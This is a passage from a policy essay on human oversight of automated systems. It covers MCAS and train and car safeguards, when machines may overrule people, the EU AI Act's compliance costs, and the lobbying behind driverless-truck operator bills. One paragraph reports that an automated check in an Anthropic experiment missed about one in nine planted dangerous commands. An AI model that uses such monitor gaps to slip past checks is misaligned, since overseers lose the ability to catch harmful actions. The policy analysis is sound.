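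Human control did save one flight. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft, cut the power to the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and the American ban lasted 20 months. In the revised design, MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate if their readings differ too much. It activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and never so strongly that the pilots can't counter it with the control column. Pilots also have to train for it in a simulator. These changes keep the software but limit how far it can override the crew when it is wrong.

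### Conditions for giving a machine priority

MCAS's function was as narrow as PTC's, and it responded to something equally measurable, so narrowness is not enough. The two systems differ mainly in what happens when they act by mistake and in how well anyone had tested for that.

| | What the machine can do | What it relies on | Likely result of a mistaken intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTC | Slow or stop a train | Position, speed, signals and track data | A delayed train |
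| AEB | Brake a car | Distance and closing speed | Sudden braking, with a risk of a crash from behind |
| TCAS | Tell pilots to climb or descend | Distance, altitude and closing speed | A brief, unnecessary manoeuvre |
| Original MCAS | Push an aircraft's nose down repeatedly | One sensor at a time | A dive that the pilots may be unable to stop |

A stopped train is usually safe, but a car that brakes suddenly is less so, which is why the dispute over FMVSS 127 centres on unnecessary braking. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so the safe response to a faulty sensor is normally for the software to do nothing and leave the pilots in control. The original MCAS instead acted on the faulty sensor's readings and pushed the nose down.

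The mandates also set testable performance requirements. NHTSA can drive a car at a dummy and see whether the car hits it. These requirements are still incomplete, since the two tests for unnecessary braking can't cover every shadow or bridge that might trigger it. MCAS passed certification, but nobody had properly tested how an unprepared crew would respond to a sensor failure.

In all of these systems, people still do the rest of the job. Train engineers run their trains, drivers steer, and pilots decide where to fly once the danger has passed. They therefore get regular practice and can often continue when the machine fails. The laws also limit the machine's authority by allowing exceptions. A train can proceed under other restrictions if its PTC equipment breaks down, and pilots can disregard TCAS if obeying it would put the aircraft in danger.

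Defenders of human-in-the-loop rules can also reply that these laws add a machine to the human operator rather than replace the operator. Positive train control (PTC) prevents a collision only when the engineer has failed to stop the train, and if PTC fails, an attentive engineer may still stop it. The laws show that a person shouldn't always be able to overrule a machine, but not that the person is unnecessary.

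### How far AI agents meet the conditions

A general-purpose AI agent meets few of these conditions. Its function isn't narrow, since the same agent may write code and arrange payments. The danger is also harder to measure than the distance to a red signal. A command to delete files can be harmless in a temporary folder but disastrous in a customer database, and the agent may not be able to see the facts it needs to tell the two apart.

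A regulator also can't easily test an agent the way NHTSA tests a car. A test track can reproduce the common kinds of rear-end collision because there are relatively few of them. An agent's possible mistakes are as varied as its work, and a new version may make different ones. Stopping is often safe for an agent, but stopping halfway through moving a company's records to a new system may leave neither the old system nor the new one working.

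The person's role also differs. An engineer with PTC still operates the train, while someone who hands a whole project to an agent may do little of the work. If the agent fails, that person may not know enough about its work to take over. The examples of trains, cars and aircraft therefore offer little support for a law that let a general-purpose agent overrule its user.

The same cases offer more support for a separate automatic limit on what an agent can do. Suppose a bank's software rejects any agent's payment over $10,000, even if the user has approved it. The limit has one function and depends on a number the bank can check. An inspector can test it with trial payments, a rejected payment leaves the money where it was, and the user can still pay by another route. Such a limit would overrule a careless human approval much as PTC overrules an engineer who misses a signal. It would not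 stop an agent from making many small payments to a fraudster unless the bank also limited the total.

Software meant to recognise every kind of dangerous action is harder to fit into this model. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped far more of the planted commands than the human testers did, but missed about one in nine. That miss rate would fail a standard comparable to NHTSA's, which turned down a request to let cars pass if they avoided a collision in, for example, five out of seven runs. NHTSA's standard is a demanding comparison, because carmakers know the test scenarios years in advance and can design for them. The check could still be a better option for a legislator than a tired human reviewer. But the experiment doesn't show how much useful work the check would block by mistake, which a legislator would need to know before making its refusals final.

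## Whether the cost of mandated oversight favours large firms

Human review costs money, and critics argue that a law requiring it protects established firms from new competitors. Their argument combines claims about two kinds of cost, which favour different firms.

Some oversight costs are fixed, meaning they stay about the same however many decisions a system makes. A company has to work out what the law requires, write documentation, train staff, build an interface that lets the reviewer reject an output, and perhaps pay for an audit. If this costs €300,000 a year, it takes 30% of revenue at a firm with annual sales of €1 million and 0.3% at one with sales of €100 million. Fixed costs therefore favour large AI developers and deployers over small ones.

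Reviewing individual decisions is a variable cost, because it rises with the number of decisions. An automated lender can assess one more application for a few cents, so it can undercut a bank whose staff read every application. If the law requires a person to review each one, an automated lender of any size loses some of that advantage. This benefits businesses that rely on staff, which may be small local banks.

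For an automated firm that makes n decisions a year, the average cost of a decision is

F / n + m + r

where F is the yearly fixed cost, m the cost of running the software once and r the cost of one review. Suppose F is €30,000, m is €0.10, and a review takes five minutes of an employee who costs €32 an hour, or €2.67. A firm making 10,000 decisions a year pays €5.77 for each. A firm making a million pays €2.80, because the fixed cost adds only three cents. But the larger firm would have paid €0.10 without the law, so its costs have risen 28-fold.

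A law requiring an operator in every robotaxi adds mostly variable cost. It would hurt even a very large developer such as Waymo and help taxi firms that employ drivers. A law requiring elaborate documentation would give Waymo an advantage over a start-up. Under SB 947, an employer that uses software the bill covers has to learn the rules and prepare notices whether it dismisses two people a year or 2,000. Corroboration adds work to each dismissal, but managers usually spend time on a dismissal anyway, so most of a small employer's extra burden would probably be fixed.

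### Review and the price advantage of automation

How far a review requirement protects labour-using businesses depends on how long the review takes. Suppose a bank employee needs 20 minutes to assess a loan application by hand, which costs €10.67 at the same hourly rate. Leaving out fixed costs, the automated lender's position is as follows:

| Time a reviewer spends on each application | Automated lender's cost per application | Saving compared with the bank |
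|---|---|---|
| None | €0.10 | 99% |
| 10 seconds | €0.19 | 98% |
| 5 minutes | €2.77 | 74% |
| 15 minutes | €8.10 | 24% |

If reviewers rubber-stamp decisions, the lender keeps almost all of its advantage. Giving reviewers more time and fewer cases, as some defenders propose, is closer to the bottom row, where most of the advantage disappears. A legislator who wants careful review of every decision has to accept that it will protect businesses that still do the work by hand from competition.

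That may be fair, because the lender's low price may partly reflect mistakes that harm its applicants. Suppose the software gets 10% of applications wrong, and the reviewer catches half of those errors but spoils 2% of the right outputs. Among 1,000 applications, review corrects 50 decisions and spoils 18. That is a net reduction of 32 errors for about €2,670, or €83 each. If a wrong loan decision does more than €83 of harm, the review is worth its price and the bank's gain is a side effect. If the reviewer removes no errors, the law raises the lender's costs without making its decisions more accurate. The complaint about protectionism is therefore much stronger where the argument from error also succeeds.

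Large firms may also review more cheaply than small ones. In the queueing model used earlier for delays, a firm with one reviewer and 45 cases an hour takes an average of 12 minutes to finish a case, including the wait. A firm with ten such reviewers and 450 cases an hour takes about two minutes. Both firms pay the same wages per case, but the small one would have to hire a second reviewer to be as fast.

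Most published support for the variable-cost claim consists of examples. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* argues that a person would have to review each step an automated tutoring product takes, because the GDPR's preamble advises against solely automated decisions about children. This review would remove much of the product's cost advantage over a human tutor. But choosing a pupil's next exercise probably isn't significant enough for the GDPR's Article 22 to apply. Deciding whether she passes a course might be.

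In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) describes companies that dismissed senior staff to pay for AI and now employ them as contractors, often at higher rates, to supervise the software that replaced them. She doesn't estimate how common this is, and she supports oversight, which she expects to cost a little at first and save a great deal later. Her account still suggests that a deployer can save less on wages than it expected, even if the software works.

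### What the EU expected oversight to cost

The most detailed official estimates come from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the European Commission ordered before proposing the AI Act. They based their estimates on a hypothetical average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks each requirement would involve, estimated how long these would take, and multiplied the time by a labour cost of €32 an hour. Most of the experts they consulted thought that rate too low for AI staff.

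Renda and colleagues estimated that human oversight would cost €7,764 a year, made up of €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's time, €500 for software, and €864 for 27 hours of other work, such as training. They cautioned that they didn't know what kind of oversight the law would demand, and their figure does not vary with the number of decisions the system produces.

Under the definition of a working year used for the €7,764 estimate, a tenth of an employee's time is 195 hours, enough to spend five minutes on each of 2,340 decisions. A deployer whose system makes 100,000 decisions a year would need more than 8,300 hours to review them all at that pace, at a cost of about €267,000. The estimate is reasonable for someone on the loop who watches for anomalies, which the AI Act often allows, but it would greatly understate the cost of a rule that put a person in the loop for every decision.

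In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission described human oversight as overwhelmingly an operating cost for organisations that use AI, and estimated it at €5,000–8,000 a year. Its headline total of €100 million to €500 million for all high-risk systems in 2025 excludes this cost because it covers only suppliers. As a measure of what the Act costs, that total therefore omits the expense most relevant to human-in-the-loop rules.

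Renda and colleagues put the cost of all five technical requirements, including oversight, at €29,277 a year, or 17% of the cost of developing the average system. The larger expense for a small developer was a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. To estimate that expense, Renda and colleagues relied mainly on Koen Cobbaert, an expert in health software at Philips, who described what a firm with 100 employees would pay under the EU's rules for medical devices. They assumed that half of most set-up and audit costs were fixed and the other half rose with the number of employees.

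For a firm that has no such system and launches one product, their formula gives these totals for the first year:

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

The table fits the critics' argument about fixed costs, but its pattern follows largely from an assumption about how costs divide, and nobody measured that pattern across firms of different sizes. Six of the 11 workshop participants who gave written feedback considered Cobbaert's figures the most realistic. Renda and colleagues suggested that small firms may make simpler products that need less work, which would narrow the gap.

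Human oversight accounts for little of this burden. It adds €7,764 to the first-year cost for a firm with 100 employees, an increase of only 2% to 3%. If the EU dropped only the oversight requirement, a small developer would still face nearly all of the fixed cost. These estimates are therefore better evidence against the Act's quality-control and certification duties than against its rules on human oversight.

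### The dispute over the €400,000 figure

Critics soon derived much more alarming figures from the study's estimates. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a policy organisation, Mueller said that a typical small or mid-sized firm using a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS, the think tank that had led the original study, objected to both numbers. It pointed out that Mueller seemed to have applied the 17% to all spending on AI, although the main requirements cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. It added that he had ignored the steps companies would take without a law, such as checking that their products work. The study's upper estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to about €4.4 billion including certification, a seventh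 of Mueller's figure.

The €4.4 billion depends heavily on the 10% assumption. Mueller counted about 35% of economic sectors by value as high-risk. CEPS replied that the Act covers particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students or decides who gets a place, but not every program a school uses. CEPS has the better reading of the proposal, but its 10% was a guess, made before anyone had settled the list of high-risk uses.

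CEPS's criticism of the €400,000 figure is less convincing. It suggested that Mueller had probably added the top estimate for setting up a quality management system, about €330,000, to the €71,400 yearly cost of maintaining it. But the study itself adds these costs, giving a range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a firm with 100 employees. Mueller's more serious mistake was to apply the top of that range too broadly. According to Tech Monitor, his report defined a small business as one with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, and the study's highest estimate for 50 employees is €319,000. In addition, the duty to have a quality management system falls on firms that provide high-risk AI, so a company that buys and uses a product would not normally pay for one.

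The parties also disagree about how many firms would have to set up a quality management system from scratch. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff called it misleading to include the cost of these systems, because most companies making AI already have one. That may be true of a medical device manufacturer, but Renda and colleagues expected small firms to be less likely to have one. Firms that already had a system would still pay an estimated €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and certify one product.

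Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that the cost would take 40% of the profit of a firm with €10 million in turnover and a 10% margin. The arithmetic is correct for the first year if the firm pays the full €400,000. In later years, the €71,400 for maintenance would take about 7%.

None of these figures shows whether the Act would change which firms succeed in the market. Evidence on AI governance published by the UK government includes the same criticism of the EU study, that a total for compliance costs can't reveal a disproportionate effect on small firms or how much of the cost firms pass on to customers. Direct evidence is still scarce because the high-risk duties don't yet apply. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a policy brief from October 2025, draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with people affected by the Act. Human oversight was a recurring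 concern, and the brief recommends updating the provisions on it. Such interviews can identify companies' concerns, but they don't measure how much compliance costs small and large firms.

### What happened after the GDPR

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began in May 2018, the websites' use of these vendors for EU residents fell by 15%.

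Websites were more likely to drop smaller vendors. In a 2020 version of the paper, Johnson and colleagues estimated that this raised the relative concentration of the vendor market by 17%, and found that the increase came mainly from vendors that use personal data.

A market can become more concentrated even if its largest firms lose business. Suppose large vendors have 80 of 100 contracts with websites and small ones have 20. If the large vendors lose four contracts and the small ones lose 11, the total falls by 15%, but the large vendors' share rises from 80% to about 89%.

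This is good evidence that a demanding law can favour large suppliers, at least at first. AdExchanger's article on the study, *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds*, described the harm as short-term. The study is weaker evidence about fixed costs, because compliance spending is only one possible cause. Johnson and Shriver's *Data minimization & concentration* lists two others. Well-known firms may obtain users' consent more easily, and websites may choose large vendors in the expectation of better products or safer legal compliance. A small vendor could lose customers for either reason even if complying with the law cost it nothing.

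Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, reported a much larger effect. They used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. They also estimated a model of consumer demand for apps and developers' decisions to launch them. In that model, the GDPR reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

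Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) responded that the paper lacked a key variable and a control group of comparable apps that the GDPR did not affect. They thought other factors might explain the changes better, and that the estimate of how many apps left was probably too high. The fall in new apps matters because the critics' argument is about entrants, but without a control group it is hard to separate the law's effect from other changes in the store at the same time. A count of missing apps also does not show that large developers gained the users.

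The main problem with using either study against human-in-the-loop rules is that both measure the GDPR as a whole, and Article 22 is only one of its many provisions. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* lists duties for app developers that include asking permission to use personal data for advertising, and letting customers see, correct, erase and move their data. These duties could easily have driven out a small advertising vendor or a free app that never made a decision covered by Article 22.

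Surveys of what companies spent on complying with the GDPR don't establish how costs vary with size either. Renda and colleagues collected several. In one, from Dublin, nine out of ten small and mid-sized firms spent €5,000, and more than four in ten larger firms spent over €20,000. In another, 74% of small and mid-sized firms spent more than $100,000. The gap suggests that the surveys covered very different firms or counted different expenses.

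California may provide a better test after SB 947 takes effect in July 2027. Researchers could compare employers there with similar employers in states that have no such law, to see whether small employers are more likely to stop using automated tools or whether the market for those tools becomes more concentrated. They would still have to separate the effects of the duty to corroborate from those of the duty to notify employees. The AI Act will be harder to study, because its oversight rules will take effect at the same time as its requirements for data, documentation and quality management.

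### Whether clear rules can help entrants

A law could also help new companies compete. The European Commission argued in its impact assessment that enforceable rules would lead customers to trust AI more and buy more of it, and that legal certainty would make it easier for suppliers to launch products. An unknown start-up might gain more than a well-known firm from showing that it meets a legal standard.

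In its proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission said that separate national laws would fragment the market. This is a good argument about fixed costs. If each of the EU's 27 countries had its own oversight rules, a start-up that wanted to sell everywhere in the EU might have to meet 27 sets of requirements, which a large developer could afford much more easily. But the argument supports having one rule for the whole EU, and doesn't show that the rule should require human review.

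The argument about trust is less certain, because the Commission did not measure how much trust the Act would create or who would benefit. Johnson and colleagues' findings point the other way, at least in the short term, because websites dropped small vendors more often than large ones even though the GDPR gave the whole EU common rules. Customers who can't easily check whether a supplier complies may choose the one with the bigger legal department. A certificate from a credible independent body could reduce this problem, but getting one would itself be a fixed cost.

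### Exemptions and other relief for small firms

The usual answer to the problem of fixed costs is to exempt firms below a certain size. Illinois did this for audits in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether the largest AI developers have followed their own safety plans. Smaller developers don't have to pay for an audit.

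The exemption may matter more than usual because few auditors are ready for this work. In The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski write that large accounting firms still need to add expertise in advanced AI to their auditing methods, while many specialist laboratories have research relationships with the developers they would examine. The Malackowskis founded an AI assurance company and would benefit from more demand for audits, but a shortage of qualified auditors would plausibly raise fees. Small AI developers might be unable to afford fees that large ones would barely notice.

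A more obvious drawback of exempting small firms from human review is that an employee who loses her job because of a wrong score is harmed just as much at a firm with 20 staff as at a larger one. Small firms may also have less expertise to notice that a system is faulty. Together they can affect many people, since 1,000 firms making 1,000 decisions each make as many as one firm making a million. SB 947 avoids this gap by covering employers of every size, but the burden is relatively heavier for small ones.

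Revenue and staff numbers are also poor measures of how much harm an automated firm can do. Each additional decision costs so little that a company with five employees could screen hundreds of thousands of job applicants. A threshold based on the number of people affected, or on the seriousness of the decisions, would track the risk more closely. Regulators would find it harder to check, because they can look up a company's revenue but may have to rely on the company to count its decisions.

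Any threshold can also discourage growth. If a firm with a 10% profit margin has to pay €300,000 a year once it crosses the threshold, it needs another €3 million in annual sales to cover the cost. Phasing in the requirements would soften this effect but complicate the law.

Governments can reduce fixed costs without exempting anyone. The Commission's 2021 proposal included regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under a regulator's supervision, and required certification bodies to consider small firms' interests when setting fees. Participants in Renda and colleagues' workshop suggested letting small firms share quality management systems, or subsidising their tests as Singapore does. The law can also place most of the fixed cost on the developer of a standard product. A small deployer then pays a share of that cost through the price instead of repeating the work.

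These measures do little about the cost of reviewing each decision. Exempting small firms from review would restore their price advantage over businesses that use human labour, but only until they grew past the threshold. Until then, their customers would lose the protection of review. Without an exemption, the main way to reduce the cost without rushing the reviewer is to review fewer decisions. In the lending example, if a person spent five minutes on one application in ten, the average cost per application would be €0.37, and the lender would keep about 97% of its price advantage over the bank.

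## Safety advocates and economic beneficiaries on the same side

Businesses and workers who would gain from a human-in-the-loop rule have a reason to lobby for it, and they can cite safety as the reason for the rule. Critics of mandates often explain such campaigns with the American economist Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory.

### Yandle's theory

In the late 1970s, Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government. He expected companies to oppose costly rules, but as he recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), some were afraid he would get rid of the rules. They reminded him of bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally and gain customers when the law closes bars on Sundays. Baptists support the same law for moral reasons, which politicians can cite in public, and regulators get a law that is easy to administer.

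The exact form of the law matters to the bootleggers. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle pointed out that bootleggers would not support restrictions on drinking on Sundays, although Baptists might. One of his modern examples is a 1977 American law that required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed it, and so did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal. A simple limit on emissions would have let power companies comply by buying cleaner coal from the West.

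A law requiring an operator aboard a driverless truck resembles the scrubber rule. People who fear crashes may want it, and it would let truck drivers keep their jobs. A limit on crashes might satisfy the people who fear them, but it would not protect drivers' jobs once driverless trucks could meet it.

### Capture and ordinary lobbying

Regulatory capture is a related idea, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. People often trace it to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there. Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. He expected any industry or occupation with enough political power to try to keep out competitors, citing building unions that used building codes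 against labour-saving materials.

By the early 1930s, every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Trucks were then a new competitor to the railways, which had an interest in strict limits. Stigler found lower weight limits in states with shorter railway journeys, where trucks competed with railways most. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore take the railway's business. That difference is hard to explain as a way to protect the roads. But Stigler also found higher limits in states with better roads, as one would expect if legislators cared about road damage too.

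An industry can capture an agency or lobby for a subsidy without a moral ally. Yandle added the claim, which he called a footnote to the work of Stigler and Sam Peltzman, that moral argument and money succeed only together. A critic who explains a law Yandle's way therefore has to find one group that profits from it and another that supports it on principle.

### Colorado's operator bills

Colorado's legislature passed an operator requirement two years in a row, and Governor Jared Polis vetoed it both times. HB25-1122 passed the House 55 to 9 and the Senate 27 to 8, and Polis vetoed it on 29 May 2025 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Driving System Commercial Motor Vehicle*, 2025). Its successor, HB26-1286, passed 59 to 4 and 27 to 8, and he vetoed it on 28 May 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles*, 2026). These majorities exceeded the two-thirds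 needed to override a veto, but the 2026 session had ended before Polis vetoed the bill.

The 2026 bill covered self-driving commercial vehicles rated at 26,001 pounds or more. A person with a commercial driver's licence had to be in the cab, monitor the driving and intervene if necessary, and had to sit in the driver's seat if the truck carried hazardous materials. The penalty would have been $1,000 for a first conviction and doubled with each later one, reaching $512,000 for a tenth.

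As introduced by its sponsors, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1286* would have put the requirement to voters on 3 November 2026. Colorado's governor can't veto a measure that legislators refer to the voters, so a referendum would have bypassed Polis. But the House removed the referendum before passing the bill, and a Senate committee voted four to three against the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, which would have restored it.

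The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, campaigned for the bill on both safety and jobs. In Teamsters Local 455's *Union Urges Lawmakers to Let Voters Decide on Human Operator Requirements* (2026), a driver called the Rocky Mountain region "already difficult to navigate" and said fully autonomous trucks there would be disastrous for public safety. He said they also threatened the livelihoods of thousands of drivers. The union made both arguments in 2025 too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polis Vetoes Bill Restricting Self-Driving Trucks in Colorado* (2025).

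The driverless-vehicle companies also made both safety and economic arguments. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026) told senators that automated trucks don't drive drunk, text or fall asleep, and that requiring an observer would in effect ban the trucks. It also said the United States was short of about 78,000 truck drivers, and cited a government-funded study in which automating long-haul trucking added 26,400 to 35,100 jobs a year nationally. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents technology companies, had asked Polis to veto the earlier bill.

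None of them offered much evidence about heavy trucks in Colorado. The industry association cited more than 145 million autonomous miles, but didn't say how many of those miles heavy trucks had driven. Polis relied on future benefits. Miami Herald's *Gov. Jared Polis' first vetoes of year include social media warrants bill* (2026) quotes his concern that the bill might keep Colorado from innovation "that would improve safety in the future".

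The witnesses at two Senate committee hearings, listed in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB25-1122* (2025) and the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1286* (2026), show who took which side:

| Hearing | Spoke for the bill | Spoke against the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2025 | Teamsters Local 455, the transport union SMART, Colorado Motor Carriers Association | State Patrol, state transportation department, Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, the self-driving truck companies Kodiak and Einride, the technology trade group TechNet |
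| 11 May 2026 | Teamsters Local 455, Colorado AFL-CIO, Climate Jobs Colorado | State Patrol, state transportation department, Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association |

These lists fit Yandle's theory less well than critics might expect, because the Baptists are hard to find. No road-safety organisation spoke for either bill at these hearings, so the unions mostly made the safety argument themselves. This is closer to Stigler's account of an occupation protecting itself. The Motor Carriers Association represents trucking companies, which employ labour, and its reasons aren't in the record. Some of its members may have worried about competing with driverless fleets when they couldn't afford their own.

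The State Patrol's opposition is awkward for the bill's defenders, since its officers deal with truck crashes and don't profit from self-driving trucks. But the State Patrol and the transportation department both belong to the executive branch that Polis heads, so their testimony may not have been independent of his views.

Public opinion is also a simpler explanation for the large majorities. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* notes that voters do not appear in Yandle's 1983 article. The Teamsters say polls consistently find voters overwhelmingly opposed to sharing the road with driverless vehicles. If so, legislators had a good electoral reason to vote for an operator requirement, whatever the unions wanted.

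The proposed referendum raises a similar doubt. Stigler thought a direct and informed vote would reject import quotas that enriched the oil industry at everyone else's expense. The Teamsters asked for a direct vote on their bill, which would be surprising if they thought the public would see it as a favour to drivers. However, voters might not have known what the requirement would cost them, and a referendum would also have bypassed a governor who had vetoed the idea before.

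### California's truck rules

California had been the only state to prohibit large self-driving vehicles, partly because unions objected to the loss of jobs, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles lifted the prohibition in April 2026. Companies must test with a safety driver and complete 500,000 miles at each stage of certification, according to *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks*, from the Reason Foundation, a think tank that opposes the bill, traces the bill's wording to two California bills that Governor Newsom vetoed, AB 316 of 2023 and AB 2286 of 2024.

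Teamsters California sued in August 2026 and asked a judge in Alameda County to set the new rules aside. The case was still pending at the end of that month. The union's main claim is about procedure. A California agency must carry out a full economic assessment if a new rule's costs or benefits exceed $50 million in a year. Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the DMV estimated a cost of $5.8 million, while the union calculates direct costs of almost $288 million in the first year, or almost $576 million with indirect costs.

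The union's figure includes what truck companies would spend on buildings, vehicles, test drivers and technicians. The union is therefore using evidence of new investment to block rules that it says will destroy jobs. Both effects are possible, because a company could hire a few hundred technicians and still replace thousands of drivers. If the union wins on this claim, the court will have found that the DMV skipped an economic study, but the ruling won't show whether the trucks are safe.

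Estimates of the jobs at risk differ widely. The complaint refers to more than 200,000 employee drivers whose jobs might eventually disappear, while Bonk (2026), in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, gives the union's figure as around 400,000. The Los Angeles Times puts the number of drivers in California's freight trucking at more than 130,000. Different definitions of a truck driver may explain part of the gap. Even the lowest figure is well above the national shortage of 78,000 drivers that the driverless-vehicle industry cites, so vacancies alone would not absorb the losses if driverless trucks eventually replaced most drivers.

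The union's co-chair, Peter Finn, correctly pointed out that robotaxis had blocked emergency crews and stalled during the San Francisco power cut. But he exaggerated when he said that "any time anything goes wrong at all, the system completely fails", since Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. His members have an interest in keeping their jobs, but the DMV's 500,000-mile test is still too short to establish how often a driverless truck will kill someone. At the national rate, human drivers would have about one death in 83 million miles.

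### Washington, D.C.

In Washington, D.C., the companies are the ones that need a new law, so unions that want to keep drivers only have to block it. Bill 26-0684 would allow fully driverless robotaxis, giving Waymo and its competitors access to a new city. Members of the Teamsters and of two other unions, representing service and transit workers, testified against the bill on 13 July 2026, when it was at the hearing stage.

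The union argued mainly about work and mentioned safer streets only briefly. In Teamsters Local 639's *Legislation is a Big Tech Handout with No Worker Protections* (2026), the local's president complained that the bill failed to protect workers, and a member said driverless cars would be a disaster for someone like him because his job paid his bills and gave him good health care. The statement's title is open about the economic motive that critics accuse unions of hiding behind safety. The statement also lists seven states where bills to legalise driverless vehicles had failed that year. Opponents don't need to pass an operator requirement where the law already keeps such vehicles out.

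### SB 947 and the Illinois audit law

Organised labour also pushed for California's limits on automated dismissals. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 7, the vetoed predecessor of SB 947, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

Yandle's theory explains less about SB 947, because workers gain from it in a different way. A truck driver benefits from an operator requirement even if it prevents no crashes, because it creates a paid job in the cab. A warehouse worker benefits from a duty to corroborate mainly if it stops her employer from dismissing her because of a wrong score, which is also the public justification for SB 947. She gains almost nothing if managers rubber-stamp the scores. Union sponsorship is therefore weak evidence that SB 947 serves a hidden purpose, although unions may gain influence by getting it passed.

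Companies sometimes support rules that restrict them. OpenAI and Anthropic backed Illinois's audit law for the largest AI developers. The law exempts smaller developers, which weakens the suspicion that the two companies wanted to raise smaller rivals' costs, but they might still gain public trust or head off a stricter law. Companies' positions don't settle whether the audits will make AI safer, or whether an operator would prevent crashes under the Colorado bills that driverless-vehicle companies opposed.

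### Motives and safety

A law can improve safety even if the people who lobbied for it make money from it. Conversable Economist (2022) describes Peltzman's view that rules with good effects on health or safety may still restrict competition. His example is American drug approval, whose costs large established companies can bear far more easily than small innovators can. To show that an operator requirement is bad for safety, a critic needs evidence about crashes and what operators do to prevent them, not a list of the requirement's supporters.

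Workers with a financial interest may also know things that regulators and developers don't. Someone who drives a loaded truck through the Rockies has learned how brakes behave on a long descent and what to do when a load shifts. That driver also has a reason to exaggerate how hard the job would be to automate. The sensible response is to test the specific claim, for example by running an automated truck down the route and recording how often a safety driver has to take over.

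### Testing the theory against the bills

In 1999 Yandle named several clues that an alliance of bootleggers and Baptists had shaped a law, including rules that dictate a technology instead of a result and rules that are stricter for newcomers than for existing producers. He also described regulation as the product of a costly political bargain, which makes it hard to remove. This suggests that such a law will probably have no expiry date and will stay in force despite evidence that it isn't needed.

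The Colorado bills took the predicted form. Both required a person aboard, however good the safety record. In 2026, Polis's office suggested limiting the bill to cases such as oversized vehicles, school buses and hazardous loads, but the bill's supporters refused. The narrower bill would have left out most ordinary freight, and with it most of the jobs. But one would also expect people who sincerely believe that any heavy truck is dangerous without a driver to refuse.

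Yandle himself also offers an innocent explanation for the form of the bills. Regulators like simple, uniform rules, such as requiring someone in the cab, because they are cheaper to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. The 2026 bill's exemption for truck-mounted attenuators makes good sense on safety grounds alone. These trucks carry a cushion to absorb crashes and shield road crews, so a person aboard would be sitting in a vehicle that is meant to be hit.

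The evidence fits the prediction about expiry dates less well. The official summary of the 2025 bill mentions no expiry date, but in March 2026 a House committee amended the new bill so that the requirement would end on 1 September 2031. The head of the State Patrol would have had to report on its safety effects by 1 November 2030 and recommend whether to keep it. Legislators may have added this to win over Polis after his first veto. Still, a group that cared only about permanent protection would be unlikely to choose an agency that had opposed the law to review it. The review would have been difficult because Colorado would have had no heavy trucks running without operators for comparison, so the State Patrol would have needed data from other states.

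Nobody can yet say whether an operator law would survive contrary safety data, because neither Colorado bill took effect. The closest case is California's prohibition, which lasted about a decade before the DMV lifted it over the unions' objections. A better test would come if a state adopted an operator requirement, and driverless trucks elsewhere then built up a safety record as good as Waymo's.

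### Whether the theory can fit any outcome

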